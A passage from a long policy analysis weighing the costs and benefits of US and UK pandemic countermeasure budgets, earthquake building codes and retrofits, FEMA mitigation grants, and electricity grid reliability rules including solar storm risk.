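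Countries may also hold back on building vaccine factories in the hope that others will pay, because factories in one country ease demand on those elsewhere. Glennerster and colleagues found that the United States would still benefit from acting alone. A programme to vaccinate 70% of Americans within six months would be worth $61 billion more than waiting, or $183 a person.

### How the American system works

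The main American agency for this work is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Department of Homeland Security first decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents count as "material threats" to the country. There are 17, including anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. A group of agencies led by ASPR then decides which vaccines, drugs and tests the country needs and how much of each.

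The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the early research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of ASPR, pays companies to take promising products through late trials and scale up manufacturing. Once a product is far enough along, Project BioShield, a fund that BARDA manages, buys the first supplies, which gives the company a guaranteed customer. The Strategic National Stockpile later takes over storing the product and replacing it when it expires.

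The smallpox vaccine Jynneos is going through these steps. BARDA is supporting a more stable, freeze-dried version and buying doses to replace those used in the 2022 U.S. mpox outbreak. ASPR expects the stockpile to take over the vaccine in 2027, at a cost of $120 million a year.

The system is much better suited to known weapons than to an unknown virus. Project BioShield buys products only for listed threats, and Congress gives pandemic influenza its own budget line, but neither covers a new coronavirus. According to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), BARDA's current funding does not cover buying products for other emerging diseases or taking them through the last stages of development. Congress provided $10 million a year in 2025 and 2026 for "Disease X", the name officials use for a pathogen nobody has identified yet.

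### The accounts for 2025 to 2027

The table gives ASPR's budget by fiscal year in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from its *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*. The 2025 and 2026 columns are appropriations.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, development | 909.3 | 944.3 | 654.4 | −289.9 |
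| Project BioShield | 825.0 | 850.0 | 725.0 | −125.0 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308.0 | 308.0 | 308.0 | 0 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 918.2 | 938.2 | 938.2 | 0 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | 2.4 | 2.4 | 327.0 | +324.6 |
| Central staff and running costs | 255.5 | 255.5 | 289.8 | +34.3 |
| Hospital and health care readiness | 305.1 | 307.1 | 29.8 | −277.3 |
| Disaster medical teams | 78.9 | 76.9 | 64.9 | −12.0 |
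| Smaller programmes | 25.2 | 10.2 | 0 | −10.2 |
| Total | 3,627.6 | 3,692.6 | 3,337.1 | −355.5 |

The White House proposed moving most staff costs into one central line in 2027, so the table shows 2025 and 2026 as if that change had already happened. Without the adjustment, the cut to BARDA looks like $395.6 million, the figure in ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. About $106 million of that is staff pay that would only move to another line. ASPR's adjusted figures for central costs in 2025 and 2026 don't add up to its totals, so the table uses the sum of the older lines in ASPR's operating plan.

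The largest increase in the request, labelled "pandemic preparedness and biodefence", would pay for a reserve of the active ingredients of essential medicines, which the United States now buys largely from abroad. The reserve would help if a pandemic interrupted trade, but it would not speed up a vaccine. The request leaves out the $10 million for Disease X and the $240 million in grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies.

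Congress rejected similar cuts a year earlier. The White House had asked for $2.83 billion for ASPR in 2026, and Congress voted $3.69 billion, about 31% more.

For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's bill would give ASPR $3.6 billion, $44 million less than in 2026, according to the committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. A summary by the committee's Republican majority highlights a $105 million increase for developing and buying medical products. The total still falls because the bill also cuts $237 million from hospital preparedness, as R&D World reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. The 2027 amounts remain proposals until Congress enacts them, and in early December ASPR was still running on the same stopgap law as NASA.

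### What the agencies think they need

By law, ASPR must also give Congress a five-year estimate of what full preparedness would cost. In July 2026 it estimated $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, across ASPR, NIH, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The table compares ASPR's part of the 2027 estimate with actual and requested budgets, in millions of dollars. Its BARDA row includes BioShield, pandemic influenza and staff.

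| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 estimated need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 2,148 | 2,208 | 1,793 | 13,735 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,052 |

The estimated need for BARDA is more than six times what Congress voted for 2025 and nearly eight times what the White House requested for 2027. ASPR calculates a shortfall of $33.5 billion over the five years if funding stays at the 2026 request. Congress voted more than that for 2026, and if ASPR's budget lines stayed at the enacted level, the shortfall would be about $2 billion smaller.

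The estimate lists what officials would buy without a budget limit. ASPR describes it as "professional judgement" that takes no account of competing priorities, and it does not include how many deaths each item would prevent. Prashant Yadav, a medical supply specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that the estimate lacks a cohesive plan for preparedness. CIDRAP is an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Yadav thought that dividing responsibility among several agencies made it hard to set priorities, especially if Congress provides only part of the money.

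A rough calculation suggests that much higher spending could pass a benefit-cost test. Covid killed about 1.2 million Americans, so a 1% annual chance of a repeat means 12,000 expected deaths a year. Preventing all of them would be worth about $170 billion a year at the American VSL. Permanently raising BARDA's annual budget from $2.2 billion to $13.7 billion would be worthwhile if the extra money prevented about 810 of those deaths a year, or 7%. Nobody has shown that it would, and some of the money is for anthrax and chemical weapons rather than pandemics.

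The list is also weighted heavily towards influenza, which accounts for $15.65 billion of the five-year need. Products aimed specifically at coronaviruses and several other virus families get $1.42 billion between them. ASPR plans to spend more on technologies that work against many diseases, such as vaccine platforms that companies can adapt quickly. These would also help against a new coronavirus.

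ASPR expects the yearly cost of replacing old products that BioShield first bought to rise from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029, almost as much as the stockpile's entire 2026 budget. Every successful product therefore adds to the stockpile's future costs, and without more money the managers have to let something else run out.

### Twenty years of rising and falling budgets

In November 2005, when an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu had killed fewer than 100 people, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Congress approved about $6.1 billion over the following months. The money paid for vaccine factories, antiviral drugs and stockpile supplies, including more than 100 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles. Legislators funded these preparations before a disaster, although they were responding to alarming news.

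When a milder influenza pandemic arrived in 2009, Congress added $7.65 billion in emergency money, and the stockpile sent out about 85 million of its respirators. Its managers did not replace most of them. The stockpile's yearly budget fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2013, as Congress limited spending across the government, and the managers prioritized drugs and vaccines that no one else would stock. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

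In March 2020, Congress provided about $16 billion for the stockpile, whose regular budget was $705 million a year. Operation Warp Speed, the programme to develop Covid vaccines, had a budget of about $18 billion by the end of 2020. It paid companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished, which risked wasting money but saved months. All federal Covid relief, including payments to households and businesses, totalled about $4.6 trillion, more than 1,200 times ASPR's budget for 2026.

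In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, including $24.2 billion for vaccines. It asked for at least $15 billion to begin. The House passed a bill with about $10 billion for preparedness and local health departments, but the Senate never passed it. In 2022 the White House raised its request to $81.7 billion over five years, and Congress did not approve that either. Congress did increase regular budgets, including BARDA's, which rose from about $600 million in 2021 to $950 million in 2023 and has since grown roughly in line with prices.

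The Trump administration began cutting pandemic and vaccine funding in 2025. In March the health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments, though a court blocked the cuts in states that sued. In May it cancelled a contract worth about $590 million with Moderna for bird flu vaccines, while the virus was spreading among American dairy cattle. In August, BARDA began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus, so companies can redesign them quickly. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that they protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. mRNA vaccines had prevented many Covid deaths but were less effective at preventing infection.

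ASPR published its estimate in July 2026, after a recent hantavirus outbreak and during an Ebola outbreak in Africa. The licensed Ebola vaccines and treatments are only for the Zaire species of the virus. ASPR listed developing products against another species, Bundibugyo, among the work BARDA would start as needed during the outbreak response.

### Britain's influenza plan

By 2009 the British government had also bought enough antiviral drugs to treat half the population in an influenza pandemic. Between 2006 and 2013 it spent about £560 million on two of them, Tamiflu and Relenza. It wrote off £74 million of Tamiflu, largely because hospitals and other health services had not kept proper records of how they stored it. In 2014 a review of the trials by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that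 it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers, using the records of hospital patients, concluded that it reduced deaths.

The UK's public inquiry into Covid, chaired by Heather Hallett, reported in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 for influenza. Its planners assumed that a new virus would inevitably spread, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead instead of stopping transmission. They had no plans for mass testing and contact tracing on the scale Covid required, and had hardly considered lockdowns. The inquiry recommended a new strategy covering several kinds of pandemic, and a national exercise at least every three years.

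The emergency purchases that followed cost far more than the old stockpile. The health department spent about £12 billion on protective equipment in 2020–21 and wrote off £8.7 billion of it, partly because it had paid very high prices and partly because some equipment was unusable. That loss was more than 15 times what the government had spent on the antivirals.

In December 2024 the UK government agreed to buy 5 million doses of a vaccine against H5 bird flu. In 2025 it promised £1 billion towards a national biosecurity centre at Weybridge, the site of its main animal-disease laboratory, and ran a pandemic exercise involving every government department.

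The British government also has a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which opened a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire in 2025. The factory makes vaccines for routine use, which keeps its staff in practice, and Moderna has agreed to produce up to 250 million doses a year there in a pandemic. At that rate, it could make two doses for 70% of Britain's population, about 97 million in total, in under five months. That would meet the six-month standard Glennerster and colleagues used if an mRNA vaccine worked against the disease and Moderna could start production almost at once.

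## Engineering rules: earthquake codes for buildings

Governments protect people from earthquakes mainly through building codes, which set a small allowable risk in law. American engineers now design ordinary new buildings to have about a 1% chance of collapsing in an earthquake over 50 years.

### From a hazard map to a collapse risk

The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth-science agency, lists the faults and zones that produce earthquakes and estimates how often each produces earthquakes of each magnitude. For every possible earthquake, it calculates how hard the ground would shake at a given place. Combining these results gives a hazard curve, which shows how often shaking at that place exceeds each level. The agency repeats the calculation across the country and maps the level of shaking that has a chosen chance of being exceeded.

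Until the 1990s American codes were loosely based on shaking with a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years, a return period of 475 years. In 1997 the engineers who draft the national provisions changed this to 2% in 50 years, or 2,475 years. In coastal California the 2,475-year shaking is only about one and a half times as strong as the 475-year shaking. In parts of the central and eastern United States it is several times as strong, because great earthquakes there are rare, and a building designed for the 475-year level might not survive one. Engineers design for two-thirds of the mapped shaking because they expect a building that meets the code to withstand at least one and a half times its design level without collapsing.

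Designing buildings for shaking with the same 2% chance of occurring did not make them equally safe. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007) attributes this to uncertainty about how much shaking a building can withstand. If every building collapsed at exactly the mapped level of shaking, the chance of collapse would be 2% everywhere. But some buildings collapse in weaker shaking and others survive much stronger shaking, so the risk depends on the whole hazard curve.

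The current method combines that curve with a fragility curve, which gives the chance that a building collapses at each level of shaking. The standard fragility curve assumes a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped level. The table gives a worked example for an invented site where shaking twice as strong happens a quarter as often.

| Shaking, as a multiple of the 2,475-year level | Times per 100,000 years | Chance of collapse each time | Collapses per 100,000 years |
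|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 485 | 0.12% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 121 | 3% | 3.6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 22.4 | 16% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 7.9 | 35% | 2.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 5.6 | 57% | 3.2 |
| Above 3 | 4.5 | 85% | 3.8 |
| Total | | | 17.6 |

The total chance of collapse in 50 years is about 0.9%, and about three-quarters of that comes from shaking stronger than the mapped level. To raise it to exactly 1%, the mapmakers would lower the design shaking at this site by about 6%. In their real calculation, the design shaking fell by up to about 30% around New Madrid in the Mississippi valley, near Charleston in South Carolina and on the Oregon coast, and changed by less than 15% almost everywhere else.

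The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted the 1% target in the 2010 edition of its design standard, ASCE 7, and has kept it since. The target was roughly the average risk that buildings in the western states already faced under the earlier maps. The engineers extended this existing level of safety to the whole country rather than using a benefit-cost analysis to set a new one.

Buildings in some places miss the risk target. Near a well-known fault, the maps cap the design shaking at what a large earthquake on that fault would probably produce, even if the probability calculation gives a higher figure. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) reports that these caps leave buildings at higher risk mainly in coastal California. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) reports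 that the standard fragility curve may also underestimate the chance of collapse where the geology is unusual. One example is subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another and shaking can last several minutes.

The target also applies to each building separately, while an earthquake strikes a whole city at once. In a city of 100,000 buildings that all just met the target, an average of 1,000 would collapse every 50 years. If the whole city shook at the mapped level, however, the fragility curve implies up to 10,000 collapses in a minute or two. Most real buildings are probably stronger than the curve suggests, but the code sets no limit on a city's total losses.

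### Who writes the code and who pays

The Building Seismic Safety Council, part of the non-profit National Institute of Building Sciences, drafts the national provisions with money from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to its *BSSC Project 17 Final Report*, a committee of USGS staff and the council's volunteers and staff worked from 2015 to 2018 on the rules for the next maps. Earlier committees of this kind had set the rules for about ten years at a time. ASCE 7 incorporates the provisions, and the International Code Council, a private association, refers to ASCE 7 in its International Building Code. According to NEHRP (2012), the federal earthquake programme, most American municipalities use that code, which has a new edition every three years.

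Model building codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. Many adopt an edition years late or amend it. Local inspectors then check the plans and the building work. The owner pays for the extra steel and concrete and passes some of the cost to tenants and buyers.

Earthquake resistance usually adds about 1% to a few percent to the construction cost of an ordinary new building. The frame makes up only around a fifth of the total cost, and the rest is spent on items such as walls, wiring and plumbing, which change little when the frame is made stronger.

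### What the codes save

The most widely quoted estimates of the benefits are in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, a series of studies by the National Institute of Building Sciences. According to the International Code Council's *NIBS releases study on value of mitigation*, the main result is that building to the 2018 codes instead of the previous generation saves $11 for every $1 spent, and $12 for earthquakes alone.

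| Measure | Benefit per $1, all hazards | Benefit per $1, earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Building to the 2018 codes | $11 | $12 |
| Building beyond the codes | $4 | $4 |
| Retrofitting private buildings | $4 | $13 |
| Federal mitigation grants | $6 | $3 |

The researchers used the national hazard estimates to project the damage that buildings of each design would suffer over 75 years, then compared the reduction in damage with the extra construction cost. The benefits they counted included fewer deaths and injuries, less post-traumatic stress, less property damage and shorter business interruptions, according to Building Design + Construction's *Hazard mitigation provisions in codes save lives and protect property*. They valued each death prevented at about $9.5 million, in line with the Department of Transportation's figure at the time, and discounted future benefits at about 2.2% a year.

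If the benefits arrive evenly over 75 years, a benefit-cost ratio of 12 at a 2.2% discount rate falls to about 10 at 3% and a little under 5 at 7%. Earthquake codes would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at either of the rates in the restored Circular A-4. The International Code Council, which publishes the codes, helped fund earlier editions of the study, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the study's estimates were considerably too optimistic.

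Most of the savings come from California, where damaging earthquakes are frequent. The benefit-cost ratio could therefore be below 1 in cities where they are rare, even though the national average is 12.

### The dispute over Memphis

Memphis, Tennessee, lies near the New Madrid Seismic Zone, which produced a series of earthquakes of about magnitude 7 or more in the winter of 1811–12. Sand that earlier earthquakes forced to the surface points to similar events around the years 900 and 1450, which suggests one roughly every 500 years. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of another such event within 50 years is about 10%.

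The International Building Code incorporated the 2,475-year maps in 2000, and Memphis faced requirements comparable to those in California. In 2003, the geophysicist Seth Stein of Northwestern University and two colleagues argued that the city should not adopt the new requirements. They put the cost of new construction in the Memphis area at about $2 billion a year and estimated that the code could add 10% or more, or at least $200 million a year. FEMA estimated the area's average annual earthquake loss at $17 million. On those figures, a code that prevented all earthquake damage would save less than nine cents for each dollar spent.

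Stein's group also thought the mapped hazard was too high. USGS had assumed that the 1811–12 earthquakes reached magnitude 8, while newer research put them closer to 7. Reports from St. Louis at the time described fallen chimneys and a few cracked stone houses, which suggested weaker shaking than the maps predicted. The group also questioned the assumption of a constant yearly chance. If strain has to build up again after each earthquake, the chance of another within 50 years could be 0.4% or even 0.01%. With only three dated events, they preferred to call it simply "low". They suggested designing for 500-year shaking and comparing the cost with that of other ways to save lives, such as flu shots and safer highways.

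Under the 500-year proposal, buildings in Memphis would not be designed for the great earthquakes that people there worry about. Suppose a great earthquake comes every 500 years and half of them shake a site in the city harder than a given level. That level has a return period of about 1,000 years. Nearly every great earthquake would shake the site harder than the level with a 500-year return period.

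After Memphis relaxed its rules, the USGS seismologist Arthur Frankel, who led work on the maps, made a similar point to one of Stein's co-authors. In a January 2008 message (Frankel 2008, in *The balance*), he objected that the city now let builders design ordinary ten-storey buildings for forces 45% lower than its earlier code had required. The new level was well below the typical shaking expected from a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes, and below the shaking reported in Memphis in 1843, when a magnitude 6 earthquake struck Arkansas.

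Engineers working for the National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested the cost estimate by designing six typical buildings for Memphis under both the older local code and the 2012 national code. The national code made the buildings much stronger and added about 1% or less to construction costs. At 1%, Stein's estimate of $200 million a year would fall to $20 million.

The $20 million is still more than the $17 million of annual loss. If the code eventually halved the loss, it would save $8.5 million a year and would have to justify the other $11.5 million by preventing deaths, which FEMA's loss figure leaves out. Today's VSL is worth about $8 million in 2003 dollars, so the code would need to prevent about 1.4 deaths a year, or some 700 in an earthquake that comes every 500 years. A 2009 study by the Mid-America Earthquake Center estimated that a magnitude 7.7 earthquake would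 kill 3,500 people across eight states, with Memphis the largest city near the fault. On these numbers the national code roughly breaks even, which is much better than the tenfold shortfall that Stein's group calculated but much worse than the national ratio of 12.

The result still depends on how likely the earthquake is. Stein has since argued that the zone may be shutting down, because satellite measurements show almost no movement across it. But an expert panel that reviewed the evidence for USGS in 2011 concluded that the zone remained a significant hazard. USGS puts the chance of a repeat of 1811–12 at 7% to 10% over 50 years. If the true figure were 0.4%, the stricter code would be a poor investment even if it added only 1% to construction costs. The later cut of up to 30% in the mapped shaking partly met the critics' objections, although the mapmakers made it to equalise the risk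 of collapse, not to save money.

### Old buildings

A new code does nothing for existing buildings, and strengthening a building later costs far more than designing it properly at the start. Stein's group estimated that a retrofit costs 25% to 33% as much as a new building.

The Pacific Northwest has many such buildings because scientists recognised the danger late. The Cascadia subduction zone, off the coast between northern California and Vancouver Island, last ruptured along its whole length in January 1700. Geologists found the evidence in the 1980s, and Oregon's code did not take full account of it until the 1990s. Estimates of the chance of another earthquake of about magnitude 9 within 50 years range from roughly 7% to 15%. FEMA's planning figure for such an earthquake is about 13,000 deaths. Some 8,000 of these would be from the tsunami, and stronger buildings inland would not prevent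 them.

If the earthquake has a 10% chance of happening in 50 years, the remaining 5,000 or so deaths average about 11 a year. Preventing them would be worth about $150 million a year at the American VSL, which has a present value of $5 billion at a 3% discount rate if the benefit is permanent. Retrofits that prevented all those deaths would therefore have to cost less than $5 billion to be justified by the lives saved alone. They would also prevent a great deal of damage, but owners have to pay for them immediately and may never experience an earthquake. Portland has more than 1,600 unreinforced brick and stone buildings. In 2018 the city council only required their owners to post warning signs. Owners sued, a federal judge blocked the rule, and the council repealed it in 2019.

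California has gone further with its hospitals. In 1971 the San Fernando earthquake destroyed part of a veterans' hospital and killed 49 people there, more than half of the earthquake's victims. The state then set stricter rules for new hospitals. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake it passed SB 1953, which also covered existing ones. The law gave hospitals until 2008 to strengthen or close buildings at risk of collapse, and until 2030 to make their buildings able to keep working after a major earthquake.

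The state gave no general funding, and the cost estimates kept rising. In 2002 RAND, a research institute, estimated the cost at about $41 billion, and in 2007 at up to $110 billion. In 2019 it put the cost of meeting the 2030 standard alone at between $34 billion and $143 billion. Legislators let many hospitals postpone the 2008 deadline to 2013, and some to 2020 or later. In 2024 the governor vetoed a general extension of the 2030 deadline but signed a law that lets small, rural and financially distressed hospitals apply for up to three more years.

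At the current value of a statistical life (VSL), the 2030 standard would have to prevent between about 2,400 and 10,000 deaths for the lives saved alone to justify its cost. No American earthquake since San Francisco in 1906 has killed as many as 200 people. The case for the standard depends on the benefit of keeping hospitals open for everyone else who is injured, which nobody has measured well.

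In 2015 Los Angeles chose cheaper targets, ordering owners to strengthen about 13,500 wooden apartment buildings with weak ground floors, often open parking spaces, within seven years of receiving notice. One such building had collapsed in the Northridge earthquake and killed 16 people. The work typically costs $60,000 to $130,000 per building, and landlords may pass half the cost on to tenants. At $100,000 per building, the programme costs about $1.35 billion and would break even if it prevented about 95 deaths. The same ordinance gave owners of older, brittle concrete buildings 25 years, because strengthening those is far more expensive and disruptive.

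### What enforcement adds

Japan rewrote its code in 1981, requiring buildings to stay standing in very strong shaking as well as to resist damage in moderate shaking. The earthquake that struck Kobe in January 1995 killed more than 6,400 people, most of them in collapsed houses. In one survey of central Kobe, about 28% of the buildings from before the new code had collapsed or suffered severe damage, compared with about 8% of the newer ones. Some of the difference comes from age, since timber rots and steel rusts. Later in 1995 Japan passed a law to promote retrofitting, and local governments subsidised inspections and repairs. By 2023 about 90% of Japanese homes met the 1981 standard, mostly because owners had replaced old houses.

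Türkiye also had a modern code, which it had strengthened in 1998, 2007 and 2018. On 6 February 2023 earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 killed more than 53,000 people there and thousands more in Syria. Many of the buildings that collapsed were recent. Until 2019 developers chose and paid the private firms that inspected their work. Successive governments had also granted amnesties that let owners pay to register buildings that broke the rules. The 2018 amnesty legalised millions of properties across the country without requiring an engineer to check them.

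Poor enforcement does not explain every collapse, because in parts of Hatay province the ground shook harder than the code's design level, and some buildings that met the code would have failed too. Erzin, a town also in Hatay, reported no deaths. Its mayor credited a refusal to allow illegal construction, while geologists pointed to the firmer ground beneath the town. Even so, about eight times as many people died in Turkey as in Kobe, although Turkey's written rules were stricter than those most of Kobe's buildings had followed.

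### Federal grants for mitigation

American taxpayers do help fund some projects through FEMA's mitigation grants to states and cities, which support work such as retrofits and flood walls. The largest competitive programme for work before a disaster is Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which President Trump's first administration introduced in 2020. It covers every natural hazard. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) counts $15.7 billion in requests for the $4.8 billion available in the programme's first four rounds.

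FEMA announced on 4 April 2025 that it was ending the programme, which it called "wasteful and ineffective". This stopped about $3.6 billion in planned projects, according to *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program* (Aoun Angueira, Associated Press, 2026). A group of states sued, and in August a federal judge barred FEMA from spending the money on anything else. In December the judge ruled the termination unlawful. FEMA still did not reopen the programme, so the states went back to court and won an enforcement order on 6 March 2026. FEMA invited new applications on 25 March, offering a total of $1 billion for two annual rounds.

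The cancellation made existing delays worse. FEMA had already been taking a median of seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, showing that FEMA had reimbursed only $62 million by March 2025. FEMA then made no awards for 11 months. By late March 2026 it had committed about $1 billion of the $4.6 billion it had selected for projects since 2020.

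The new round gives states an incentive to adopt the latest hazard-resistant building codes (FEMA, 2026). That could achieve more per dollar than the funded projects, since private builders would then pay for the protection. FEMA has also stopped funding planning and direct technical help. Aoun Angueira noted that this could hurt small communities, which have few engineers of their own.

In September 2026 FEMA announced nearly $180 million in mitigation grants, of which only $3.8 million was specifically for reducing earthquake risk, according to The NonProfit Times' *Cities, Nonprofits Can Apply For Federal Disaster Mitigation Programs* (2026). FEMA estimates the country's average annual earthquake loss at $14.7 billion. The earthquake grants pay for inspections, code updates, drills and public education, and other agencies fund the research and the maps.

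FEMA has begun approving projects again. In November it approved more than $187 million for BRIC projects, other mitigation grants and public assistance in North Carolina, according to WWAY's *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation* (2026). The same month, CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (2026) reported that the agency was behind on approving major projects to protect Southern California from earthquakes, floods, fires and landslides.

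## Engineering rules and grants: keeping the electricity grid running

Electricity customers pay for most protection against blackouts through their bills, much as building owners pay to meet earthquake codes. A blackout lasting a few hours kills few people, but one lasting weeks across a large region could be a catastrophe. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for utilities, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Regional grid operators and state regulators generally decide how much generating capacity to keep in reserve.

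### One day in ten years

Most American planners follow an old rule that supply should fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years, on average. They simulate thousands of versions of a future year with different weather and plant breakdowns, and count the days when some customers would lose power. If the average is above 0.1 days a year, they add capacity and run the simulation again. The rule covers only generation shortages, not the storms that bring down local lines and cause most American outages.

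The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) is an association of grid engineers. ESIG's *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024) reports that many regions adopted the one-day-in-ten-years rule "without clear justification", mainly because others used it. Some regions interpret the rule as allowing one shortage in ten years, however short, and others as allowing 24 hours of shortage in ten years. In a report for FERC, the consulting firm Brattle found that differences in definitions and accounting change the required reserve by more than five percentage points.

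Each reading implies a value of lost load, the money value of a megawatt-hour that customers want but can't get. An extra megawatt of capacity supplies one more megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage. It is worth building as long as those megawatt-hours are worth more than the capacity costs, so at the margin

value of lost load = yearly cost of one megawatt of capacity ÷ hours of shortage per year.

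The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2023), which runs most of the state's grid, put the cost of a new gas turbine at about $119,000 per megawatt per year. The last column compares the implied value with the $35,685 found in a Texas survey.

| Shortage allowed in ten years | Hours per year | Implied value per megawatt-hour | Multiple of the survey value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event of 2 hours | 0.2 | $595,000 | 17 |
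| One event of 4 hours | 0.4 | $297,500 | 8 |
| One event of 12 hours | 1.2 | $99,200 | 2.8 |
| 24 hours in total | 2.4 | $49,600 | 1.4 |

A turbine also earns money by selling power in ordinary hours. If those sales covered half its cost, the implied values would halve, but a rule that allows one short event would still imply a value several times the survey value.

The survey figure comes from Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024). The survey described eight outages to each customer and asked households what they would pay to avoid them and businesses what they would lose. For an unannounced one-hour outage on a weekday afternoon, the value per megawatt-hour was $3,964 for households, $22,721 for larger businesses and $666,907 for small ones. Small businesses use so little electricity that a moderate loss per outage becomes a very large one per megawatt-hour. Only 3%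 of invited households completed the survey in the competitive parts of the Texas market, and nearly 7% did elsewhere. The Texas utility regulator adopted the $35,685 average in August 2024, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

Britain set its limit on electricity shortages using the value of avoiding them. In 2013 the government combined a value of £17,000 per megawatt-hour of lost supply with its central estimate of the cost of new capacity. This gave 2.78 hours of shortage a year, and the government set the limit at three. European Union countries use the same method, and their limits range from 1 to 15 hours a year.

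American customers therefore seem to pay more to avoid short blackouts than the blackouts cost them. The rule does much less to prevent long ones, because it counts days and ignores how many people lose power. A storm that blacked out a third of Texas for three days once in 50 years would count as an average of 0.06 days a year, which is within the limit.

Texas has since added to the rule. The Texas Administrative Code requires simulated shortages to average no more than one in ten years and to last less than 12 hours, and it limits how much demand the operator has to cut at once. NERC has been considering wider use of measures of shortage length and size, according to *Reformulating Energy Storage Capacity Accreditation Problem with Marginal Reliability Impact* (2026).

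### Severe solar storms

A solar storm could cause a much longer blackout. The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which can reach Earth within a day and disturb its magnetic field. The changing field creates a voltage along the ground. High-voltage lines connect to the ground through the transformers at each end, so a current flows up through one transformer, along the line and down through the other. At 5 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre line gets 1,000 volts, which drives a current of 200 amperes if the total resistance is 5 ohms.

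Transformers are designed for alternating current, which magnetises their iron cores in one direction and then the other, 60 times a second. The storm's current changes so slowly that it pushes the magnetism steadily in one direction. For part of each cycle the core cannot hold any more magnetism, and the field spills into the surrounding metal and heats it, which can ruin the insulation. The transformer also draws far more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields but does no useful work. This lowers the voltage across the grid and can make it collapse.

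A blackout may last only hours if the grid suffers little damage, but replacing ruined transformers takes months or years. In March 1989 a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left 6 million people without power for about nine hours. The storm also wrecked a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey.

Scientists rank magnetic storms by how far they weaken the magnetic field near the equator, in nanoteslas (nT). The 1989 storm reached −589 nT, and estimates for the 1859 storm range from about −850 to −1,760 nT. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley estimated a 12% chance of a storm of −850 nT or stronger over ten years. Riley fitted a power law, a curve on which extreme events become rare only slowly, to the storms since 1957 and extended it to larger sizes. *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) estimated that a storm of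 −1,760 nT happens about once in 500 years, or a 2% chance per decade.

In 2017, Riley and Jeffrey Love of USGS estimated the chance again, getting about 10% per decade with a power law and about 3% with a lognormal curve, which falls away faster. In 2019, David Moriña and colleagues modelled the gaps between storms and got 0.5% to 1.9%. The review *Extreme solar events* (2022) found that published estimates of the waiting time for a −850 nT storm ranged from 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93.

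| Estimate | Storm size | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | −850 nT | 12% |
| Yermolaev and colleagues, 2012 | −1,760 nT | 2% |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | −850 nT | 3% or 10% |
| Moriña and colleagues, 2019 | −850 nT | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| *Extreme solar events*, 2022 | −850 nT | 10% (range 3% to 19%) |

It is therefore unsettled whether the lower figures are more accurate than Riley's. The estimates differ partly because they use different curves and partly because researchers disagree about how strong the 1859 storm was. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) suggests that storms cannot get much stronger than −851 nT, which would make the 1859 storm about the worst possible. But by one calculation, a solar eruption that narrowly missed Earth in July 2012 would have caused a storm of −1,182 nT if it had hit directly.

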